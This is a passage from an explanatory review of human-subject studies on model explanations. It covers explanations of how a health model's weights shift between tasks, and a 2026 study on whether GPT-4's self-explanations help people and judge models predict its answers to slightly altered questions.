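For one air sample, the explanation gives 395 for PM10 and 364 for PM2.5. Someone who estimates 385 for PM10 is 10 away from the correct figure and 21 away from the PM2.5 figure, for a score of about 0.74. A negative score would suggest that the person was using the PM2.5 weights.

In the scaling study, people who saw how the weights changed did best overall. They estimated the explanation's output for the new task more accurately, confused the tasks less, recalled its weights better and described the relationship between the two sets of weights more accurately. In interviews during a smaller preliminary study, people without an explanation for the new task tended to reuse the original weights.

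The mapping method had weaker effects. It helped people understand how the attributes were related, but in the health version it was no better than a separate explanation for estimating outputs or recalling weights in the new setting, and it did not significantly reduce confusion. Some people in the preliminary study found the grid of numbers overwhelming.

These scores measure agreement with the explanation, not whether people were right about anyone's health. The underlying model classified about 83% of people correctly for diabetes and 74% for heart disease, and the weighted sums only approximated that model, with an $R^2$ of about 0.72 and 0.74. Someone who reproduced a weighted sum perfectly would make the model's mistakes as well as the approximation's. Wang and colleagues warn that if either model has learned a spurious relation, the transferred explanation can mislead people too.

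The researchers also needed a model trained for the new setting, and its outputs, to calculate the changes in weights. The method could help a doctor who switches between two existing models, but a hospital could not use it to learn how a model's weights should change for patients nobody has studied. That information was missing in most of the earlier examples of failed transfer.

### Predicting a language model's next answer

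Recent studies test whether language models' verbal explanations of their answers help people predict the models' other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if reading it makes an observer better at predicting the model's answer to a similar question.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. They altered each question in several ways, for example by changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" People and two other language models saw the original question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the altered question, with and without seeing its explanation. The human study used 50 questions answered by GPT-4, each altered in seven ways.

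Explanations improved predictions for both people and judges. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the question. When they added relevant facts, the stronger judge already predicted 63% of answers correctly without an explanation, so there was less room to improve.

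The gains may partly reflect judges' greater willingness to guess when they had explanations. Judges could decline to predict an answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on the questions with added facts was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This could be because declining counted as a mistake.

These results are more encouraging than those for apartment prices, but the task was different. Hong and Roth told people to predict the model's answer, whether or not they thought it was correct, so they didn't have to notice its mistakes. The altered questions were also similar to the originals, whereas the three-bathroom apartment was unlike anything participants had practised on.
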